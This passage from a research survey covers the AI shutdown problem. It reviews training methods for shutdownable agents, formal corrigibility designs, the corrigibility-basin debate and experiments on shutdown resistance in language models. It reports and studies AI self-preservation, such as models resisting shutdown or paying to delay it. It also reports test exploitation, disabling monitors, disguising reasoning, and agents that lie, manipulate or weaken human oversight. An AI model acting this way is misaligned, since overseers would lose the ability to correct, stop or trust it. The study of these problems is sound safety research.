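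Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths and the agent chose the long life in the first two rounds. In round 3, a perfect score earns 0.9 with another long life and about 1.11 with a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate. It does best by choosing each length half the time and performing as well as possible either way. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested the method on simple agents in small grid worlds and found that they learned to do both.

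In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) moved to agents that use neural networks. The agents collect coins of different values on a grid until a fixed shutdown time, which they can delay by stepping on one particular square. The researchers trained the agents for 100 million steps with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids that the agents had not seen in training. A randomness score measures how evenly an agent divides its choices between the two episode lengths, from 0 if it always picks the same length to 1 if it picks each half the time. A usefulness score measures the share of the available coin value that the agent collects for the length it picked.

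| Agent | Randomness, ordinary reward | Randomness, DReST | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| A2C | 0.000 | 0.769 | 0.635 | 0.742 |

These figures are averages over five training runs. The gain in usefulness, 11% for PPO and 17% for A2C, surprised Cullen and colleagues. The agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids but worse on the new ones, so the researchers suspect that random choices keep an agent from fitting its training grids too closely.

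### When choices are only roughly random

An agent whose choice probabilities are the same in every grid would get a randomness score of 0.75 by choosing one length about 79% of the time, well short of an even split. By Thornley's definition, this agent lacks a preference just as much as one that splits its choices evenly, because it does not always choose the same length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* accordingly holds that rough training is enough, because the argument from POST to Neutrality applies once choices are "non-trivially" random.

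On that reading, the approach tolerates very imperfect training. But the definition also covers an agent that picks the long life 99 times out of 100, and an agent can choose randomly even when it has a preference. It may value the long life at $d$ more than the short one but choose noisily, picking the long life only 79% of the time. Raising the chance of the long life from 10% to 90% is worth $0.8d$ to this agent, so it will usually resist shutdown if resisting means giving up less than that. Its choices between definite lives look the same as those of an agent that lacks a preference, so only a test in which resisting means giving up something of value can tell the two apart.

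Cullen and colleagues ran such a test on language models. In the April 2026 version, they reported near-maximum randomness for the model they trained. They later found that the order of the answer options had partly caused their earlier language-model results, and they reran the experiments with larger models, random option order and brief reasoning before each answer. The figures here, including those for the grid worlds, come from the 7 October update.

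Researchers trained four models, with about 8 to 20 billion parameters each, on 2,048 written scenarios. In a typical scenario, the model can shut down after 50,000 steps and produce an analysis scoring 5 or 3, or shut down after 100,000 steps and produce one scoring 9 or 7. DReST rewards the model for choosing at random between the better analysis at each shutdown time, here the 5 and the 9. After training, the models almost always picked one of these better options. The raw randomness scores understate how random the models were, because the researchers estimated each score from only eight answers. With so few answers, a model equally likely to pick either option would score about 0.90 on average instead of 1.

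The harder test used 500 scenarios of a kind not used in training. In one, a model is summarising a legal case. It has a 65% chance of being shut down after 60,000 steps, when its summary would score 3, and a 35% chance of being shut down after 110,000 steps, when the summary would score 9. It can spend time writing a script that changes these chances to 25% and 75% but lowers both scores by 2. The script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, so a maximiser writes it and a neutral agent does not. A second set of 300 scenarios offered smaller gains, with a median of 0.4 points.

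| Model | Randomness, ordinary reward | Randomness, DReST | Paid to delay shutdown, ordinary reward | Paid, DReST | Small gains: paid, ordinary reward | Small gains: paid, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

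DReST reduced costly interference in all four models, although no training scenario had involved paying to change the chance of shutdown. But the trained models still paid in at least two thirds of their answers on the main test, while a neutral agent would score 0% in the last four columns. gpt-oss-20b, which made the most random choices, paid more often than Granite, which made the least random ones. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but a high randomness score does not ensure that a model refuses to pay.

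*Towards Shutdownable Agents* considers whether DReST merely makes every answer noisier, which is unlikely. Noise alone would move each rate towards 50%, but in two models the rate on the small-gain test fell below that. The models also made sensible choices in control scenarios. They influenced shutdown 95% to 100% of the time when this improved the score for some length and lowered it for none, but only 3% to 8% of the time when it lowered both the length-specific scores and the expected score. A neutral agent would refuse whatever the gain, but the models refused more often when there was less to gain, so a weaker preference for the higher expected score fits the results better than no preference.

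The models were also answering questions about an imagined shutdown, and language models may behave differently when a shutdown interrupts a task they are carrying out.

### Trades, and whether the gap lasts

Philosophers have long objected that incomplete preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. The ice cream customer might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, since she has no preference between the flavors in either swap. She would then have something she likes less than what she started with, and would pay to get the original back. An agent that foresaw this might complete its own preferences as a precaution, and would then no longer be neutral about shutdown.

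Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. For example, it could refuse any option that is worse than one it has already given up. The customer would then keep her pistachio. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson considers this policy irrational because it makes choices depend on the past. Thornley thinks engineers need not settle that question, because they can build an agent that sticks to its plans, and such an agent has no reason to complete its preferences.

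The objection is also weaker once people deploy the agent. All its options are then same-length lotteries, and Neutrality+ gives it complete preferences among those. The gap in its preferences affects only its choices in training, where lives have definite lengths. Complete preferences in deployment protect the agent from the trades, but they also explain why, when resisting shutdown loses the agent nothing, resisting and not resisting are in an ordinary tie that any small gain can break.

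Later training may threaten the gap more than clever traders do. In the language-model experiments, training with the ordinary reward lowered every model's randomness score, from 0.23 to 0.03 in Qwen3-14B. A company that trained its model with DReST and then continued with ordinary rewards might therefore bring back a preference about length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* proposes that companies use DReST in the environments where they would have trained their agents anyway.

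### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem describes only an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. He adds an earlier stage to the model, in which a person may make such a request. The request can change the agent's choice because it is evidence that carrying on may turn out badly. Suppose staying on is worth 100 to the agent if all goes well and −10,000 if it leads to a catastrophe, while shutting down is worth 0. If the request raises the agent's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe above about 1%, it would rather shut down.

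An agent that respects people's wishes would also violate the theorem's sixth assumption once somebody had made a request, because hiding the button would then defy that person. Thorstad accepts that agents will not always do what people want, but thinks an agent that sometimes goes against people's wishes is very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

If the agent shuts down because the request changes its beliefs, the off-switch game's tolerances for error apply. An agent with a sign error in its reward function learns nothing useful from the request. Respect for people's wishes would provide a separate margin for error, but only if it outweighs what the agent gains by staying on. An agent that would obey a request but would rather not receive one also has a reason to keep its operators from making it. Thorstad's dog, similarly, drops the unmentionable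 thing when told to but still has a reason to eat it where nobody can see him. Thorstad's own version of the shutdown problem also forbids the agent from preventing the request.

He objects to the remedy on the grounds that neutral agents perform worse. He compares their reasoning to a bad argument against paying taxes. The authorities will either jail the taxpayer or not, and the taxpayer is better off with the money in both cases, so he should not pay. This argument leaves out the fact that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent likewise does the best it can for each length of life and ignores that it could live longer.

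In a grid where the best short life collects 1 coin and the best long life collects 100, an agent that chooses each equally often averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Both have a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each life only with others of the same length. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long life can make this loss arbitrarily large. An agent that meets Neutrality also loses coins when chance decides the length. For example, it would refuse to spend 1 coin to raise the chance of the long life from 10% to 90%, leaving its owner about 78 coins worse off on average.

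Thornley replies to the charge of bad reasoning that the taxpayer's argument fails because the taxpayer prefers being free and poorer to being in jail and richer. The neutral agent has no such preference between a long life and a short one. This makes the agent coherent, but its owner does prefer the 100 coins and so still loses something. The loss is smaller where people control how long the agent runs, since they can leave it on, and larger where the agent itself would have had to prevent an early end.

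Neutral agents can also be reckless at their users' expense. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user \$1 legally or steal \$2. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 1% to 99%, and an agent that avoids early shutdown brings in another \$100 either way. The agent steals because stealing brings in more whether or not it is shut down early, so the user can expect about \$3 instead of \$100. Thornley replies that the agent will let people shut it down and retrain it to dislike theft. That works for mistakes that people can survive and correct.

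The cause is that the agent ignores its own effect on the chance of shutdown, and retraining would not change that. The conflict between indifference and sensible bets also shows this. In the example that combined alarming or reassuring behaviour with long or short projects, two of the four actions were worth 0.8 on average and the other two 0.1. A neutral agent always takes one of the actions worth 0.1, whatever weights it gives to the two lengths, because each action worth 0.8 is slightly worse than one of them at both lengths.

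Thornley argues that neutral agents would still guard against some things that could stop them working. A robot hit by a car may stay switched on and lie in the road, collecting nothing, for the rest of its life, however long that is. Avoiding the car therefore improves its result for a given length of life, so a neutral robot has reason to look before crossing.

Whether the loss in performance is worth accepting depends partly on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without the remedy. Thorstad also examines a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that resistance is likely. They assume that training determines an agent's rewards only in situations it has met, and that every reward function that fits those situations is equally likely. For any such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, there is another in which the rewards for shutdown and for a state the agent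 can keep returning to are swapped. If the agent cares enough about the future, the swapped function favours staying on. The more such states there are, the smaller the share of functions that favour shutdown.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. He thinks an agent could similarly learn to honour shutdown requests in new situations, though he accepts that training should include more of them.

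*Towards Shutdownable Agents* presents POST as a failsafe in case that kind of learning goes wrong. It acknowledges that the failsafe would be poor if POST were as hard to instil reliably as good values. Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil because the condition is simple and trainers can directly observe which length an agent chose. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other training targets carry over to unfamiliar situations.

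## Designs that aim for a margin of safety

Other designs try to make the agent strictly prefer accepting shutdown to resisting it, rather than leaving it indifferent. An error then changes the agent's choice only if it is larger than the margin between the two options. How large an error a design can tolerate depends on the assumptions made about the agent's judgement, the agent's concern for the future and the people who supervise it.

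### Ranked safety terms

One way to create a margin is to give safety far more weight than work. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, scores an agent on five terms:

1. Deference, $U_1$, is +1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. It is −1 if the agent acts without asking or switches itself off.
2. Switch access, $U_2$, is 0 if the agent leaves the off switch as reliable as it would have been had the agent done nothing, and negative otherwise.
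3. Truthfulness, $U_3$, is +1 if everything the agent tells people is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, $U_4$, runs from 0 down to −1 as the agent changes a chosen set of other quantities, such as the chance that somebody can switch it off.
5. Task utility, $U_5$, lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximises the sum of the terms, each multiplied by a weight, with $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0$. Three further conditions make safety dominate:

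$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5.$$

The first condition makes the loss from acting without asking larger than the possible gain. Deference falls from +1 to −1, so the agent loses $2\alpha_1$, and it can gain at most $2\alpha_3$ from truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ from low impact and $2B\alpha_5$ from the task. The second condition does the same for lying. Under the third, any action with an impact loses at least $|c_{\min}|\alpha_4$, where $|c_{\min}|$ is the smallest nonzero impact penalty, and this loss is more than the agent can gain from the task.

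Nayebi proves that under these conditions the agent's best policy in a one-round off-switch game is to always ask, keep the switch working and tell the truth, and then to do the task as well as it can. The agent would ask even if it were certain that its action was good and the human almost always judged wrongly, because it earns its score by asking. In the original off-switch game, a robot with that certainty would act without asking. But people gain from this obedience only if the human uses it well. Nayebi's proof that people at least break even assumes that the human refuses whenever she expects a loss, and that switching the agent off does no harm on average.

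The margins are easiest to see with invented numbers. Let $B$ be 10 and $|c_{\min}|$ be 0.1, and let the weights be 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 1. Acting without asking then loses the agent at least $\Delta_1 = 980$, lying loses it at least $\Delta_2 = 1{,}980$, and having any impact loses it at least $\Delta_3 = 80$. If a failure loses at least $\Delta$, an agent whose average score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible can commit that failure at most $\varepsilon/\Delta$ of the time. Nayebi's bound adds up the three kinds of failure:

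$$\Pr(\text{failure}) \le \left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1} + \frac{1}{\Delta_2} + \frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)(\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the shortfall from imperfect planning, and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the agent's learned version of its total score. With these weights the first factor is about 0.014. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, a perfect planner would need a learned score accurate to within 0.18, on a scale of about 11,000 points. Once the model error passes 18, the bound exceeds 100% and is no longer useful. The bound is pessimistic, because a perfect planner would keep complying until its errors reached half the smallest margin, which is 40.

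The bound only partly covers errors in recognising shutdown or interference. Suppose the learned deference term scores one way of acting without permission as if it were waiting, giving +1 instead of −1, so the total is wrong by 5,000. This counts as model error, but it is far above 18, so the bound gives no protection and the agent will use the loophole whenever it helps with the task. One such case is enough, because the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. Nayebi's abstract refers instead to mean-squared error, which can be tiny even when such a case exists. A term that is wrong by 2 in one history in 10,000, and right in the rest, has a mean-squared error of 0.0004. Attempts to shut an agent down are probably rare in its training data, so errors of this kind are likely in those cases.

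The bound does not cover mistakes in the definitions. If designers define "off" by the state of the main program, an agent that leaves a copy running on another server may count as switched off. The model error in that case is zero, because the learned terms match the definitions perfectly. Nayebi accepts that the remaining risk lies in the coverage of the training data and the quality of evaluation.

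The third condition also assumes that very small impacts don't occur. Suppose an action makes the switch 0.5% less likely to work. The switch-access term falls by 0.005, which lowers the agent's score by 10, and the low-impact term lowers it by another 0.5 if the switch is one of ten quantities that term tracks. The task can add up to 20, so the agent may propose the action. Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to the next multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.1, even an impact of one billionth lowers the score by 100, so a tiny estimation error can make the agent reject a harmless action. Nayebi also suggests ignoring impacts below a threshold. This avoids the jump at zero but lets the agent exceed the threshold by up to 0.02 when the task gain is large enough.

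The guarantee is much narrower for an agent that acts over many steps. The deference term gives it 2,500 for every step in which it asks and nothing once it is off, so the safety terms give it a reason to keep running. If the agent values each step at 90% of the one before, it can lose 2,500 × 9 = 22,500 by being shut down. A lie that reduces its reward by 3,000 and incurs the full impact penalty of 1,000 would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of shutdown by more than about 18 percentage points.

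Nayebi's multi-step theorem excludes such cases by requiring every margin to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now and $B_{\max} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$. Since $\Delta_3$ is less than $\alpha_4$ and $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$, $\gamma$ must be below 1/9 whatever the weights. With the weights above, it must be below 0.006. The bound on failures also contains a factor that grows at least ninefold with each step and exceeds 387 million at ten steps. A further result, that people benefit on balance, requires the task utility to be at least $B$ in the worst case. Since no task utility exceeds $B$, it must equal $B$ even in the worst case, and the formula then allows no error.

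The theorem guarantees that sub-agents are obedient by assuming that any agent the system creates inherits the same five terms. Nayebi also proves that if an attacker rewrites the terms, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever break the rules, though people can still check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

### A bonus for accepting updates

Rewarding an agent for each obedient step gives it a reason to want more steps. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, avoids this by making the agent care only about the reward for its present choice. The method turns almost any goal into a version that accepts updates, which are changes to the goal that people send through designated channels. Shutdown is one kind of update. The method has three parts:

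1. With every action, the agent also decides whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives in the meantime. Refusing is free.
2. The designer estimates how much each action is worth under the original goal if the agent refuses updates. Since refusing is free, an agent with that goal has no reason to give anything up for other ways of avoiding them.
3. The agent receives this value as soon as it chooses, whether it accepts or refuses, and a bonus $\delta$ if it accepts.

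If $a_0$ is an action combined with refusal and $a_1$ is the same action combined with acceptance, the new reward in state $s$ is

$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1],$$

where $Q_G$ is the value under the original goal and the last factor is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal.

The chess robot wins 10 games if it leaves its button alone and 9 if it hides the button or alarms its operators. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting shutdown, leaving the button alone and accepting scores 10.1. Leaving it alone and refusing scores 10, and hiding it scores at most 9.1. The robot therefore prefers accepting to refusing by 0.1, and leaving the button alone to interfering by 1.

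The robot still prefers to accept shutdown when its value estimate is wrong. If it wrongly expects to win 12 games, refusing scores 12 and accepting scores 12.1. A bribe for refusing doesn't change this preference either, because the robot's reward includes the bribe whether or not it refuses.

The preference for leaving the button alone is weaker, since it comes only from what the robot loses by interfering. If a visitor offers the robot two extra games for smashing the button, smashing it scores 11.1 and the robot does so. Hudson notes that the method doesn't discourage the robot from preventing updates when it loses nothing by doing so, and advises designers to make sure the robot loses at least a little from any disruption.

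The method also depends on the agent believing that refusing works. Suppose the robot thinks that a press would stop it with probability $r$ even if it refused. Leaving the button alone is then worth $10(1 - 0.4r)$ and hiding it is worth $9(1 - 0.1r)$, so the robot hides the button if $r$ is above about 32%. If hiding the button loses only 0.01 of a game, the robot hides it once $r$ is above one in 300.

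For the same reason, the agent is likely to resist a shutdown that it has no way to refuse, such as one that arrives outside the designated channels. Hudson treats this as correct behaviour, since people want an agent to ignore an impostor's commands. The behaviour becomes dangerous if the designer does not include an emergency power cut among the designated channels.

A robot that cares about the future may also resist shutdown despite the bonus. Suppose it earns about 10 at every step, there is a 40% chance of a shutdown request now, and no requests will come later. Training was meant to give it a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0 but left it higher. With a bonus of 0.1, the robot accepts shutdown only if $\gamma$ is below about 2.4%. A bonus of 8 would raise that limit to about 53%, so a designer who doubts that training will produce a short-sighted agent should choose a large bonus.

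Because the value of each action assumes refusal, the agent still plans as though no update will change it. It therefore makes the same bad bets as an agent with utility indifference. To save a little work, it would also write construction software that ignores the shutdown button, so Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that do not accept updates. The penalty exceeds the full range of the original goal's values, so no gain can outweigh it, but it applies only to a known list of actions. Hudson suggests that training a neural network on a goal that resists updates could serve as a temporary substitute for that list, and leaves a full definition to later work.

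Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in a grid world. To reach a target, the agent must cross two tiles that usually shut it down. One tile does so through a designated channel and the other through an undesignated one. The agent can also step on buttons that disable the tiles. It should disable the undesignated tile, then walk to the target and accept a designated shutdown if one comes. The table shows how 64 trained agents of each kind behaved when both tiles were active.

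| Training | Accepted designated shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 78% | 11% | 88% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% | 86% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% | 86% |
| Unable to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% | 48% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% | 11% |

The tile sends its signal 90% of the time, so 89% is close to full compliance. The agents that couldn't refuse often disabled the tile instead, which is the behaviour that free refusal is meant to prevent. The reward of 128 should have made agents seek shutdown, since reaching the target gave only 32, but they mostly refused it. Hudson acknowledges that training did not always produce the best behaviour for a given reward, so these results show what small networks learn in a short time more than which behaviour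 is best for each reward.

In another test, agents gathered fruit and could receive a new goal when they picked unripe fruit under supervision. Agents with the transformed goal accepted 98% of these updates, and those with the ordinary reward accepted 5%. Agents given a large reward for updates accepted 96%, but they sometimes ignored ripe fruit beside them to go and get updated.

Hudson also gave three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. Hudson told them in the prompt that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected that they intended to exploit the tests.

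| Goal in the prompt | Exploited the tests | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 91.7% | 0% (not told they could) | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with the option of disabling the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Transformed version of the same goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models still exploited the tests under the transformed goal, because the method doesn't correct a flawed goal and only removes the reason to protect it. In the experiment, these models could follow a transformed goal when a prompt explained it. Hudson expects training to instil the goal more robustly but has not tested this on language models.

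### When following instructions benefits people

An agent that accepts every shutdown request helps only if people make the request when they need to. *Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, therefore sets requirements for the agent and its supervisor together. It calls an agent "shutdown instructable" if three conditions hold:

- Obedience: the agent, along with any sub-agents, would shut down if the human asked, even in situations where she never does ask.
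- Vigilance: the human asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect it to be better than letting the agent continue. The agent has to make sure that this holds.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would leave people no worse off, on average, than some neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at 0.

Carey and Everitt prove that a human with such an agent does at least as well on average as the neutral level of 0. Whenever continuing looks worse to her than shutting down, she asks the agent to shut down and it obeys. Otherwise, continuing looks at least as good. The average result is therefore at least as good as immediate shutdown, which is worth at least 0 under the caution condition.

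Utility indifference guarantees much less than this. It gives the agent no reason to tell people what they need to know or to make shutdown harmless. An agent that runs a hospital's only power supply could be perfectly indifferent to shutdown while nobody dares to press the button. Carey and Everitt list what would have to be true for indifference to be enough: the agent's best way of doing its normal work keeps the human vigilant and leaves shutdown possible, the agent considers every instruction possible, and shutdown is harmless whatever the agent has done. Even these conditions guarantee obedience only to requests that people actually make.

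The definition does not rule out all manipulation. Carey and Everitt describe an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person might let it continue because the cure outweighs the manipulation.

Their chatbot example shows why they insist on obedience. A user is equally likely to enjoy or dislike talking to the bot. The bot can obey her without manipulating her, or it can manipulate her into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then do the opposite of what she asks. Both policies stop the conversation exactly when she dislikes it, so her average utility is 0.5 under either one. But if she comes to care only about the bot doing as she says, her utility is −1 under the manipulative policy, whereas it would have been 0 if the bot had shut down.

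The conditions allow no exceptions, and Carey and Everitt argue that this is necessary. They call an agent "non-obstructive" if people do at least as well as they would if it were shut down, even if their values change, as long as the change leaves them vigilant. They prove that an agent has this property exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. In the proof, they construct, for any lapse, however rare, a set of human values under which it does enough harm to make shutdown better.

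If the possible harm were limited, a design could tolerate some lapses. Suppose the agent's work is worth 1 more than shutting down in 90% of cases, and a lapse in the other cases does 1,000 units of harm. People still gain on average as long as lapses happen in fewer than 9 in 10,000 cases overall. If a lapse could do a million units of harm, the rate would have to stay below 9 in 10 million.

Carey and Everitt also propose an algorithm that maximises the agent's reward subject to the three conditions. Relaxing these conditions would be risky, because an agent allowed to disobey in 0.1% of cases would choose those in which disobedience gained it the most, and these are probably cases where people most want it to stop. Checking vigilance and caution also requires the agent to know what people truly value. Carey and Everitt point out that a designer who could specify those values could build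 an agent to maximise them instead.

### Agents that seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson avoid having to balance the two outcomes by giving the agent no goal except shutdown. They think trainers could instil this goal by rewarding an agent whenever it shuts itself down, and that the precise weighting indifference needs would be much harder to train. A small error in the reward for shutdown cannot make such an agent resist, because it values nothing else.

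The danger is that the agent may do harm to get itself shut down. Suppose its operators promise to shut it down after a week's work, and it thinks there is a 95% chance they will keep their word. If it had a 99% chance of frightening them into pressing the button today, it would do that instead.

Goldstein and Robinson suggest shutting the agent down slowly if it misbehaves, which makes misbehaving less attractive. If a slow shutdown is worth half as much to the agent as a fast one, frightening the operators is worth 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, compared with 0.95 for working. This margin is wide, so the agent keeps working unless its trust in the promise falls below about 50% or it thinks misbehaviour has more than a 92% chance of bringing a fast shutdown. The margin depends on how much the agent dislikes delay. If a slow shutdown were worth 0.97 of a fast one, frightening the operators would be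 worth 0.96, and the agent would misbehave.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that giving an agent the goal of shutting down also avoids what they call "entrenchment". An agent told to make a thousand paperclips might keep counting them forever, because it can never be quite certain that it has finished. Once an agent has shut down, it cannot spend any more resources on making sure. Before then, however, it might try to disempower people in case a failed attempt at shutdown would be its last. Goldstein and Robinson reply that such a plan would probably bring resistance, so a straightforward attempt at shutdown would be more reliable.

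The agent's goal also has to be the one its designers intended. An agent rewarded for pressing a button may come to care about the pressing itself and disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. An agent that wants to be off temporarily may set up defences to stop people from making the shutdown permanent. Goldstein and Robinson also accept that a shutdown-seeking agent may resist attempts to change its goal, since a new goal would make shutdown less likely. Such an agent is therefore easy to switch off but not corrigible in the wider sense.

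### Whether a rough version corrects itself

These designs require the agent to have the right incentives from the start. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that approximately right incentives may be enough, because a roughly corrigible agent will help people correct the remaining flaws. The forum post *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes this argument, in which he describes a "broad basin of attraction" where designers who start anywhere inside tend to end up near the middle.

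His argument contrasts two kinds of agent. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it starts with a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, the distortion persists or grows. A corrigible agent prefers to build successors that share the overseer's preferences, even if it does not yet share them perfectly itself. The case for the basin can be set out in four premises:

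1. A roughly corrigible agent acts on its best guess about what its overseer wants.
2. Even with an imperfect guess, it can tell that the overseer would like the guess to improve.
3. Its flaws do not affect its willingness to seek and accept correction.
4. The agent and the overseer can find the flaws and fix them faster than new ones appear.

It follows that each version of the agent is closer to what the overseer wants. Critics mainly dispute the third premise. An agent that is wrong about its overseer's favourite colour will ask and learn, but one that is wrong about who the overseer is, or thinks that flattering the overseer counts as helping, may make the same mistake when it considers how to improve.

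The opposing argument holds that goal-directed agents drift away from corrigibility. *The Veto Variable* defends a version of it, which rests on these premises:

1. A capable agent pursues a goal.
2. People who can override the agent reduce its expected success.
3. The agent has some way to weaken their power that gains it more than it loses.
4. The agent does not expect overrides to correct its own mistakes.

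Such an agent has a reason to weaken human oversight, and it could do so without harming anyone. It might make itself indispensable, or influence its overseers so that they never use their power. A goal of promoting human welfare would not prevent this. Suppose 100 people can override an agent that serves 8 billion and adds up everyone's welfare. Even if capturing these overseers destroyed all of their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in 80 million. The agent would gain if freedom from oversight raised its success by more than that.

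The fourth premise is the disputed one. Christiano's agent rejects it because the agent thinks its overseer can improve it. *The Veto Variable* agrees that the incentive reverses for an agent that is uncertain about its goal, and grants that researchers disagree about how common agents with settled goals are. The argument about fully updated deference suggests that even an agent that starts out uncertain may lose its reason to welcome correction as it learns. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an agent will still treat correction as useful when it understands its overseer imperfectly or becomes very confident.

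A simple invented model shows how the width of the basin depends on this. Let $e$ be an agent's distance from full corrigibility, from 0 for a fully corrigible agent to 1 for one that accepts no correction at all. Each generation removes a share $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-e)$ of the error, so worse agents accept less correction, and training adds a new error $d$:

$$e_{\text{next}} = e - \tfrac{1}{2}e(1-e) + d.$$

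| New error in each generation | Where the error settles | Largest starting error that settles there |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | Just under 0.98 |
| 0.045 | 0.1 | Just under 0.9 |
| 0.12 | 0.4 | Just under 0.6 |
| 0.13 | Nowhere: it keeps growing | None |

When training adds little error, nearly any starting point leads back towards corrigibility, as in Christiano's picture. If each generation adds more than 0.125 of error, the basin disappears, and even an agent that begins perfectly corrigible drifts away. The third premise matters so much because the basin would have no edge if correction worked equally well however flawed the agent was.

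*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the basin as an abstract way of talking about engineering. Engineers test a system, find problems, work out their causes and design fixes, and they need the system to be corrigible because otherwise it would have reasons to interfere. On this reading, the pull towards the middle of the basin comes from the engineers' ability to find and understand problems, so it is weak for problems that tests don't reveal. Nobody can yet measure an agent's motives directly, so if an agent privately decided to obey its overseer unless the overseer threatened somebody it cared about, no test would show this until such a threat arose.

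Defenders reply that even imperfect corrigibility limits the damage. An agent that thinks seizing more resources would be disobedient will not do it, so it never reaches the extreme situations where a slight flaw in its idea of obedience would matter most. They also doubt the objection that an agent could go wrong in so many ways that it is bound to go wrong in one of them, because training probably changes an agent in only a few, related ways.

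A space probe that accepts new software by radio illustrates the disagreement. Its engineers can change almost anything, even the language they write its programs in, as long as the probe can still receive their messages. They can easily repair a mistake in the navigation software, but a mistake in the software that receives messages could leave the probe unable to receive a correction.

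## How small changes alter shutdown compliance in tested language models

Nobody has shown that trained language models maximise a utility function, and Thorstad cites work that casts doubt on whether any AI agent is well described as maximising goals. Tests on these models therefore bear only indirectly on utility indifference and the off-switch game. A test can measure how often a model shuts down under given conditions, but not a compensation term or a margin. A model may also answer the same prompt differently each time because its output is partly random, so researchers report rates, and a small difference between rates may be due to chance.

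### Adding, rewording and moving one instruction

In a 2026 study that Thorstad calls the most comprehensive of its kind, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the model got a message that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

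The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when they reworded the instruction to say that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task. Its resistance fell to 2% when they said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad thinks the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

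Moving the instruction also changed how often models resisted shutdown, according to press reports. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* gives Grok 4's rate as 92.6% without the instruction and 97% with it in the system prompt, the text in which developers set a model's general rules. The instruction worked better in the user's message, even though models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* adds that models resisted more often when told they would never run again. Both reports are second-hand, and neither explains the effect.

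### Resistance or confusion

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind rebuilt the maths task to find out why models resisted shutdown. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition. Their measure was stricter than the original because a model counted as compliant only if its next action was to run the command that would shut it down. A model that tried to save its answers first counted as non-compliant.

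| Condition | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and to keep running the command | 100% |
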